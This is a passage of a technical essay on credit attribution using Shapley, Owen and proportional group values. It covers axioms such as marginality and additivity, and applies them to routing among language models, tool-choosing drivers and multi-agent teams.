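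Additivity therefore follows. Young also points out the converse, that additivity and the null-player axiom together imply marginality. If $i$ has the same marginal contributions in $v$ and $w$, it is a null player in $v-w$, so its score there is zero and, by additivity, its scores in $v$ and $w$ are equal. For an efficient and symmetric rule, marginality is thus equivalent to the two axioms it replaces taken together.

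Marginality is easier to defend than additivity, because we naturally want a component's credit to depend on what it adds. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya say that additivity doesn't express any fairness property. But a sceptic who rejected the imaginary battles in Shapley's proof can still object to the imaginary games that appear when blocks are deleted. Neyman's result about subgames limits this objection, as it did the earlier one.

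### The same theorem for groups

Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya similarly prove that the Owen value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, marginality, symmetry between groups and symmetry within groups. Most of the proof is unchanged. In the last step, groups containing a component that every block requires are interchangeable, so they get equal totals. The required components within each group then split what remains of its total after the other members' shares are subtracted.

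Component 2 again has the same marginal contributions in P + Q as in Q, where the two symmetries give it 1/4, so marginality requires it to get 1/4 in P + Q too. Groups $A$ and $B$ are both necessary in P + Q, so each gets 1. That leaves 3/4 for component 1, and the scores must be $(3/4,\,1/4,\,1)$. The proportional group value violates marginality because it gives component 2 a score of 2/7 in P + Q but 1/4 in Q.

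They also state the theorem for Winter's extension to trees of any depth, where the symmetry conditions apply only to groups with the same parent. They leave that proof to the reader as a straightforward generalization.

On the games these theorems cover, any non-additive rule that is efficient and symmetric within and between groups violates marginality. Some additive rules that meet the same efficiency and symmetry conditions also violate it. Kamijo's two-step rule, for example, does so by giving null players a share.

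Casajus and Tido Takeng (2021), in *Second-Order Productivity, Second-Order Payoffs, and the Owen Value*, also arrive at the Owen value, but from a different condition. They require the change in component $j$'s score when component $i$ leaves to depend only on how $i$'s presence affects $j$'s marginal contributions. It implies marginality. Only the Owen value satisfies this condition together with efficiency and matching versions of the two symmetries, so additivity follows here too.

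### Do the theorems hold for monotonic games?

Alonso Meijide and Carreras Escobar define the proportional group value only for monotonic games. A theorem about all games might not hold when restricted to monotonic games, because its proof could use games that are not monotonic.

The proof by deleting blocks can turn a monotonic game into one that isn't monotonic. The adventurers' game is monotonic, but finding Ren's score requires deleting the block for Azel and Quinn. In the remaining game, Ren and Azel still win 900 gold pieces while the full party wins only 400, so adding Quinn lowers the value.

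*Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2015) solves the problem for the Shapley value with a different proof. The proof changes the game one step at a time, keeping one component's marginal contributions fixed at each step, until all the components are interchangeable. Every step can stay within the monotonic games. The proof also works for strictly monotonic games, in which every added component raises the value. Shapley's original axioms no longer single out one rule for these games. They have no null players, so the null-player axiom never applies, and splitting $v(N)$ equally satisfies the other three axioms.

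Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya say that their theorem also holds for two smaller classes, one of them the superadditive games, in which separate coalitions never lose by joining. They don't mention monotonic games, but Young's original proof can be adapted to cover these games by adding blocks instead of deleting them.

The proof starts with a game $u$ in which all groups are interchangeable and so are the members of each group. We choose $u$ so that $v$ equals $u$ minus some blocks with positive weights. We can always build such a $u$ by giving every block the same large weight, then raising the weights of blocks made up of whole groups until all the groups are interchangeable. To find $i$'s score in $v$, we add back the subtracted blocks that don't require $i$. This leaves $i$'s marginal contributions unchanged, and adding a block with a positive weight to a monotonic game keeps it monotonic.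 The proof then proceeds by induction on the number of subtracted blocks, with the same last step as before.

The theorem therefore holds for monotonic games with one level of groups, the setting of the proportional group value. That rule is efficient and satisfies both symmetries but is not additive, so it cannot satisfy marginality there.

### Credit that changes for no reason of its own

We can see the violation more simply by adding a bonus of 1 to Game Q whenever component 2 is present, regardless of which other components are. This doesn't change what component 1 contributes. Casajus and Tido Takeng note that marginality is equivalent to requiring that a component's score never change when we add a block that doesn't include it, and this bonus is such a block for component 1.

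| Rule | Game Q | Game Q with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Flat Shapley value | $(1/3,\,1/3,\,1/3)$ | $(1/3,\,4/3,\,1/3)$ |
| Nested Shapley value | $(1/4,\,1/4,\,1/2)$ | $(1/4,\,5/4,\,1/2)$ |
| Proportional group value | $(1/4,\,1/4,\,1/2)$ | $(3/10,\,6/5,\,1/2)$ |

Under the flat and nested values, component 2 receives the whole bonus and nobody else's score changes. Under the proportional rule, group $A$'s total triples from 1/2 to 3/2, while component 1's share of the group falls from 1/2 to 1/5. Component 1's score therefore rises by a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.30, and component 2 gets 0.05 less than the nested value would give it. For a bonus of size $t$, component 1 gets

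$$\Bigl(\tfrac12+t\Bigr)\cdot\frac{1/3}{2/3+t},$$

which approaches 1/3 as the bonus grows. A maintainer who followed component 1's score over time would see it improve, although only component 2's work had changed.

The rule can also lower a component's score when its contribution increases. Suppose nine useless components join component 1 in group $A$ of Game P, making eleven in all. Component 1 gets 1/2. Suppose a second task, worth 1, is then added that requires all eleven. None of component 1's marginal contributions falls, and its contribution to the full team doubles from 1 to 2, yet its proportional score falls from 0.50 to 0.42. Group $A$'s total doubles to 1, but the nine other components now have nonzero flat scores, so component 1's share of the group drops from 1 to 13/31. Component 1's nested score rises to 0.55 and its flat score to 0.59.

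This second example also violates Megiddo's condition, because only the value of the full team changed. This seems a more serious fault than the loss of additivity, because a developer whose component became more useful would lose credit and would have a reason to keep it out of the new task.

Scoring each task separately and adding the results avoids both problems, because a new task doesn't change the scores for the old ones. Component 1's score would stay at 0.25 in the first example and rise to 0.55 in the second. But the scores would again depend on how the work is divided into tasks.

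### Weaker conditions don't help much

Weak monotonicity requires less than strong monotonicity, but it still rules out the non-additive proportional rule. It forbids a drop in a component's score only when neither the component's marginal contributions nor $v(N)$ falls. Both conditions hold in the example with eleven components, yet the score drops.

For games without groups, weak monotonicity still leads to additive rules. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) cites a theorem by Casajus and Huettner that efficiency, symmetry and weak monotonicity together allow only mixtures of the Shapley value and an equal split of $v(N)$. These mixtures are additive because both parts are, but they can give null players a nonzero share. An even mixture gives $(5/12,\,1/6,\,5/12)$ in Game P.

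Dropping symmetry doesn't avoid additivity either. Khmelnitskaya (1999), in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, keeps efficiency, the null-player axiom and strong monotonicity for games with three or more components. Every rule that satisfies these axioms is a weighted average of marginal contributions over arrival orders, with weights that don't depend on the game, so it must be additive. The flat and nested values are both such averages. On the class of all games, a tree can therefore affect credit only by changing the weights on the orders.

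The two-component case is an exception. Each component has two marginal contributions, one when it arrives first and one when it arrives second. Khmelnitskaya gives component 1 the smaller of its two and component 2 the larger of its own. These scores always add up to $v(N)$, and the rule is strongly monotonic. Component 2 gets everything if a task requires both components, and also if either component alone is enough. But in the sum of these two tasks, each component adds 1 whether it arrives first or second, so the scores are $(1,\,1)$ instead of the $(0,\,2)$ that additivity requires.

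Khmelnitskaya also gives an example where the weights depend on the game, mixing two arrival orders in proportions that vary with $v$. The resulting scores are efficient, give null players zero and satisfy a limited form of monotonicity, but they violate marginality and additivity.

### Why Armstrong's axioms don't contradict Young's theorem

The first version of Armstrong's paper claims efficiency, monotonicity and symmetry without additivity. This does not contradict Young's theorem, because Young's axioms are about rules for games and Armstrong's method starts from a router's learned weights. Its symmetry and monotonicity compare the success rates of siblings in one system, and do not require a component's score to stay the same when only other components change.

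The scores do change in that case. If two siblings succeed on 80% and 60% of tasks, the first has an equilibrium weight of 0.67. If the second improves to 70%, the first's weight falls to 0.60, even though it still succeeds on 80% of tasks. Any method that reports shares of a fixed total has this property, including the Shapley value after division by $v(N)$. In Game Q with the bonus, component 1's nested score remains 1/4, but its share of the total drops from 1/4 to 1/8.

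Learned weights can also reduce a group's credit when one of its leaves improves. Suppose the three leaves in a group succeed on 70%, 70% and 45% of tasks. At equilibrium the weakest leaf gets about 4% of the group's tasks, and the group fails on 31.1% of its tasks. If the weakest leaf improves to 50%, it gets about 9% of the tasks. It is still much worse than its siblings, so the group's failure rate rises to 31.8%. Against another group that fails on 40% of tasks, the group's share of the credit falls from 56.3% to 55.7%. The improved leaf gains credit, but its siblings lose more than it gains.

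## Learned preference and counterfactual contribution compared

Armstrong's path products and the Shapley value can differ for a component even when each satisfies its own axioms. The path products describe the running system's current learned preference, while the flat and nested Shapley values describe counterfactual contribution, or how the result would change if components were missing. The remaining question is which of these an attribution should report.

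Learned preference and counterfactual contribution can differ even with only two models. Suppose model X solves 80% of problems and model Y solves 10%. A settled router gives them weights of 0.82 and 0.18 whichever problems Y solves, because its weights depend only on the success rates. Count a problem as solved if either model can solve it. If X solves everything that Y does, removing Y doesn't change the share of problems solved, and Y's Shapley value is 0.05. If Y solves only problems that X can't, removing Y lowers that share by ten percentage points, and Y's Shapley value is 0.10.

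### Eighteen models and one table of results

Armstrong compared the two kinds of score on the 18 language models and 880 LiveCodeBench problems, using the game that pays 1 if any model in the set solves the problem. Each of the $k_q$ models that can solve problem $q$ gets $1/k_q$ for it, so the exact Shapley value is

$$\varphi_i=\frac{1}{880}\sum_{q\text{ solved by }i}\frac{1}{k_q}.$$

Armstrong estimated the values from 500 random orders per problem instead of using this formula. The next step was to compare each set of scores with the models' pass rates. Two pairs of models have equal pass rates, which leaves 151 pairs to put in order.

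| Scores | Rank correlation with pass rate | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One routing run | 0.739 | About 20 |
| Mean of 20 routing runs | 0.928 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 0.980 | 1 |

On this benchmark, counting each model's successes was slightly more accurate than reading the router's weights. When Armstrong kept a running success rate for each model from the same attempts, the correlation was 0.789 for one run and 0.941 for the mean of 20. The differences from the router's results are within the variation between runs, and a router may adapt faster when success rates change.

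Pass rates are also a poor way to judge between the two kinds of score. Armstrong tried three other games, including one that values a set of models at the highest pass rate in the set. With that one, the correlation between Shapley value and pass rate rose to 0.993, with every untied pair in the right order. A model with a higher pass rate always contributes at least as much in this game, so the agreement was guaranteed and doesn't show whether the game was the right one.

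Removing models is a more informative test. The full set of 18 models can solve 87.6% of the problems. Armstrong removed models in order of learned credit, lowest first, and the remaining six could still solve 87.3%. The twelve removed models were the middle and weak tiers, which held a third of the learned credit. This ordering did as well as removing the models with the lowest pass rates first.

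The flat Shapley value also gives those twelve models far more than the 0.3 points lost by removing them together. On each problem, their share is the number of them that solve it divided by the total number of solvers, which is at most 18. Their pass rates add up to 3.92, so their Shapley values total at least $3.92/18=0.218$, about a quarter of the 0.876 available. The Shapley value includes what a weak model would add to sets without a strong one. Someone deciding whether to switch off both weaker tiers should therefore compare the value of the full set of models with the value of the set without those tiers.

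The game also assumes that the system succeeds whenever one of its models could, but the router sends each problem to a single model. With the learned tier shares, divided evenly within each tier, the system would solve roughly 61% of problems, not 87.6%. The Shapley scores here therefore describe a system with a perfect router, which Armstrong did not have.

### The factor of 9,000

The first version of Armstrong's paper says that the Shapley calculation needed 9,000 times more evaluations than the router. Sampling 500 orders of 18 models on 880 problems takes 7,920,000 evaluations, while one routing run takes 880. But each of those 7,920,000 evaluations was only a lookup in a table that Armstrong had already filled in. The formula gives the exact Shapley values from the table's 15,840 cells without sampling.

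In a live system, filling the table would take 18 times as many attempts as one routing run, but a single run gave a correlation of only 0.739. Reaching 0.928 took 20 runs, which would be 17,600 attempts if each were live, more than filling the whole table. The revised version no longer claims a computational advantage.

### Five drivers and their tools

Such a table is not enough for Armstrong's tool-routing study, where a driver model chooses among five tools that are themselves language models. Armstrong tested five drivers on seven benchmarks, with 100 problems for each of the 35 driver-benchmark pairs. The study recorded which tools each driver chose when all five were available, and the driver's results with each of the 31 nonempty subsets of tools.

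Armstrong obtained the learned scores by replaying the recorded choices and results through an added router. The router's tree had one group of three mixture-of-experts tools and one of two dense tools, which use all their parameters on every token.

The rank correlation between the learned and Shapley scores ranged from −0.80 to +1.00. It averaged +0.22 in the nine cases where the driver's favourite tool was also the best one, and about +0.01 in the other 26. Armstrong had predicted a difference in this direction, reasoning that the two scores should agree when the driver chooses well.

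The averages are weak evidence. Five tools form ten pairs, so an average of +0.22 means that the scores ranked about six pairs the same way, and +0.01 means about five, as expected from random guessing. Three of the nine cases with a good favourite had negative correlations, while the one perfect correlation came from a driver whose favourite was not the best tool. If the 35 cases are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference between the averages runs from −0.1 to +0.5. Armstrong found differences between 0.16 and 0.44 with other trees, subsets and definitions of the best tool, but these analyses reuse the same cases.

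Armstrong's main example compares two drivers on LiveCodeBench. GLM-5.1 sent 69% of its requests to DeepSeek-V3.2 and 18% to gpt-oss-120b, although gpt-oss-120b was the better tool. Qwen3.6 sent 45% to gpt-oss-120b, its most frequent choice.

| Tool | GLM-5.1, learned | GLM-5.1, Shapley | Qwen3.6, learned | Qwen3.6, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
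| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | −0.07 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.15 | −0.11 | 0.15 | −0.03 |

The Shapley scores put gpt-oss-120b first for both drivers, while the learned scores put each driver's own favourite first. This mismatch suggests GLM-5.1 may be relying on the wrong tool. Yet the overall correlation for GLM-5.1 here is +0.40, higher than the average among the drivers that chose well.

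The learned scores don't match GLM-5.1's preferences closely, either. DeepSeek-V3.2 received almost four times as many requests as gpt-oss-120b but has only a fifth more credit, because the added router also responds to failures. When a mixture-of-experts tool fails, the update moves weight to the dense group. The two dense tools therefore hold 30% of the credit, even though their recorded pass rate on LiveCodeBench was zero and their Shapley values are negative. Counting GLM-5.1's requests would be a better way to measure its preferences.

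Armstrong estimates that moving requests to gpt-oss-120b could raise GLM-5.1's success by about 30 percentage points. The estimate relies on recorded pass rates of 92% for gpt-oss-120b and 60% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but these cover only the problems that drivers chose to send to each tool. In the 18-model study, the same two models passed 80.0% and 72.8% of the full benchmark, a gap of only seven points. Qwen3-32B passed 76.9% there, against zero here. Gpt-oss-120b may well be the better choice, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Single-tool menus are better evidence because they run each tool on all 100 problems.

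### Does a restricted menu test the right system?

One can object that a driver with a restricted menu is not the system anyone deployed. Seven of the 31 menus exclude both of GLM-5.1's usual choices, which together handle 87% of its requests. These menus can strongly affect the other tools' Shapley scores. In a random order of arrival, Qwen3-Coder comes before both usual choices a third of the time. If it solves 54% of problems, its recorded pass rate, and the two dense tools solve none, those orders alone contribute about 0.18 to its Shapley score of 0.19. Nearly all of its credit would then come from situations that the deployed system almost never faces.

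A record of the system's choices cannot show what an unused tool could do. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about router training data, which contain the chosen model's result but not the results the other models would have produced. Suppose a driver always picks tool X when it is available. X succeeds 60% of the time, while Y, the only other tool, would succeed 92% of the time.

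| Measure | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 1 | 0 |
| Success lost if the tool is removed | −0.32 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.14 | 0.46 |

The driver's record contains nothing about Y, and removing Y changes nothing, so neither test shows Y's ability. Only the menu without X shows it, and the maintainer could deploy a system with that menu. The objection is therefore weak against a menu that drops one favourite, though it is strong against menus that nobody would use.

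Independent evidence suggests that drivers can prefer a tool for bad reasons. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models ten sets of five interchangeable online services, such as weather forecasts, with 100 requests per set. They rotated the order of the list so that each service came first equally often. Still, between 25% and 37% of a model's choices would have had to move to another service for all services to be chosen equally often. The match between a request and a service's description was the strongest predictor of what the models chose, and small changes to the descriptions could shift their choices.

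If all five services work equally well, any nonempty menu produces the same result, and each service has a Shapley value of one fifth of the total. Dividing credit by share of requests would instead favor the service with the best-worded description. A router that learns only from successes and failures avoids this bias because it doesn't use descriptions. If the router is added afterwards, however, its record still depends on the driver's choices.

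Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether a router's learned preferences predict the effect of removing an expert in three mixture-of-experts models. They ranked the active experts by four statistics, including how often the router used each one. At each of 200 positions in a text, they removed the highest-ranked expert and, separately, the lowest-ranked one, then compared how much each removal worsened the model's prediction. They did this for each statistic at five layers per model, making 60 tests. None showed a reliable difference, and the average difference was always less than 0.23 standard deviations.

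The result is partly due to redundancy. In the early and middle layers of one model, OLMoE, removing seven of the eight active experts made little difference on average, so no ranking could have predicted much. In its last layer, where removal mattered more, the router's weight for the word being processed had some predictive value. Unlike Armstrong's, these routers compute new weights for every input, so the study is only indirect evidence about learned routing weights, but it does show that frequent use is a poor substitute for a removal test when components overlap.

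### Choosing among counterfactual methods

Measuring counterfactual contribution still requires choosing an intervention and a way to weight the coalitions. Lu and colleagues compared four weightings for teams of language-model agents. Leave-one-out removes each agent separately from the full team. The other three are the flat Shapley value, the Owen value and the Myerson value, which is the Shapley value of a game where agents can produce value together only if a communication network connects them.

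The main experiments used GPT-5.4 agents on four benchmarks, with 100 tasks per benchmark for calculating the scores and 200 others for testing them. The agents worked independently, through an orchestrator, as peers, or with both an orchestrator and peer communication. The four interventions were removing an agent, asking a judge to imagine its removal, replacing its model with GPT-OSS-120B, and optimizing its prompt.

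The average rank correlation (Spearman's $\rho$) between leave-one-out and the Shapley value ranged from 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the intervention. Some of this agreement arises because both methods easily identify an indispensable agent. When Lu and colleagues kept that agent in every coalition, the correlation among the other agents fell by an average of 0.11.

On WorkBench, which has two duplicate agents, the correlation under removal was only 0.50 for independent agents and 0.10 for peers. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar example, in which three roles had reference scores of 3, 11 and 0 but leave-one-out scores of 0, 8 and 0. If every agent had an identical copy, leave-one-out would give them all zero, because the copy could always take over.

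The Shapley, Owen and Myerson rankings agreed more closely, with average correlations between 0.76 and 1.0, but the design guaranteed some of this agreement. The Owen value used only two groups, the orchestrator alone and all the workers together, so it equals the Shapley value in the two kinds of team without an orchestrator. The Myerson value can differ from the Shapley value only in teams that communicate solely through the orchestrator, because the communication network is complete in the others.

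Rank correlations also do not measure differences in size. If a task needs the orchestrator and all five workers, the orchestrator gets 1/6 under the flat value and 1/2 under the Owen value. Splitting the workers into several groups would have been a harder test of whether the tree matters.

Lu and colleagues then intervened on the agents one after another in ranked order and averaged the team's success rate over all the steps. Within a given setting, the four methods typically differed by only 0.009 and never by more than 0.040. This average somewhat understates their differences, because every ranking shares the same first step (no agents changed) and last step (all agents changed). Still, leave-one-out trailed the Shapley value by an average of 0.004, which is acceptable given how much less computation it needs.

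The average success rate under the Shapley ranking varied from 0.26 to 0.49 across interventions and types of team. Much of that range arises because removing agents does more damage than improving their prompts. The scores of individual agents are better evidence that the choice of intervention changes which agents look important. In every team with an orchestrator, removing it had the most harmful Shapley effect, between −0.16 and −0.34, but replacing its model had an effect between −0.04 and +0.03. On LiveCodeBench, removing the agent that writes the code had an effect of −0.62 or worse in teams without an orchestrator, but optimizing its prompt added only 0.02 to 0.03.

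This matters when someone uses the scores to decide what to improve. *HiveMind* uses Shapley values based on removing agents to choose which agent's prompt to optimize. Optimizing only the top-ranked agent's prompt gave an average success rate of 44.2% with those scores, 48.0% with leave-one-out scores based on prompt changes, and 49.1% with Shapley values based on prompt changes. The last method used almost five times as many tokens as leave-one-out. Scoring prompt changes, the intervention actually being made, gained 3.8 percentage points, and evaluating every coalition added only 1.1 more.
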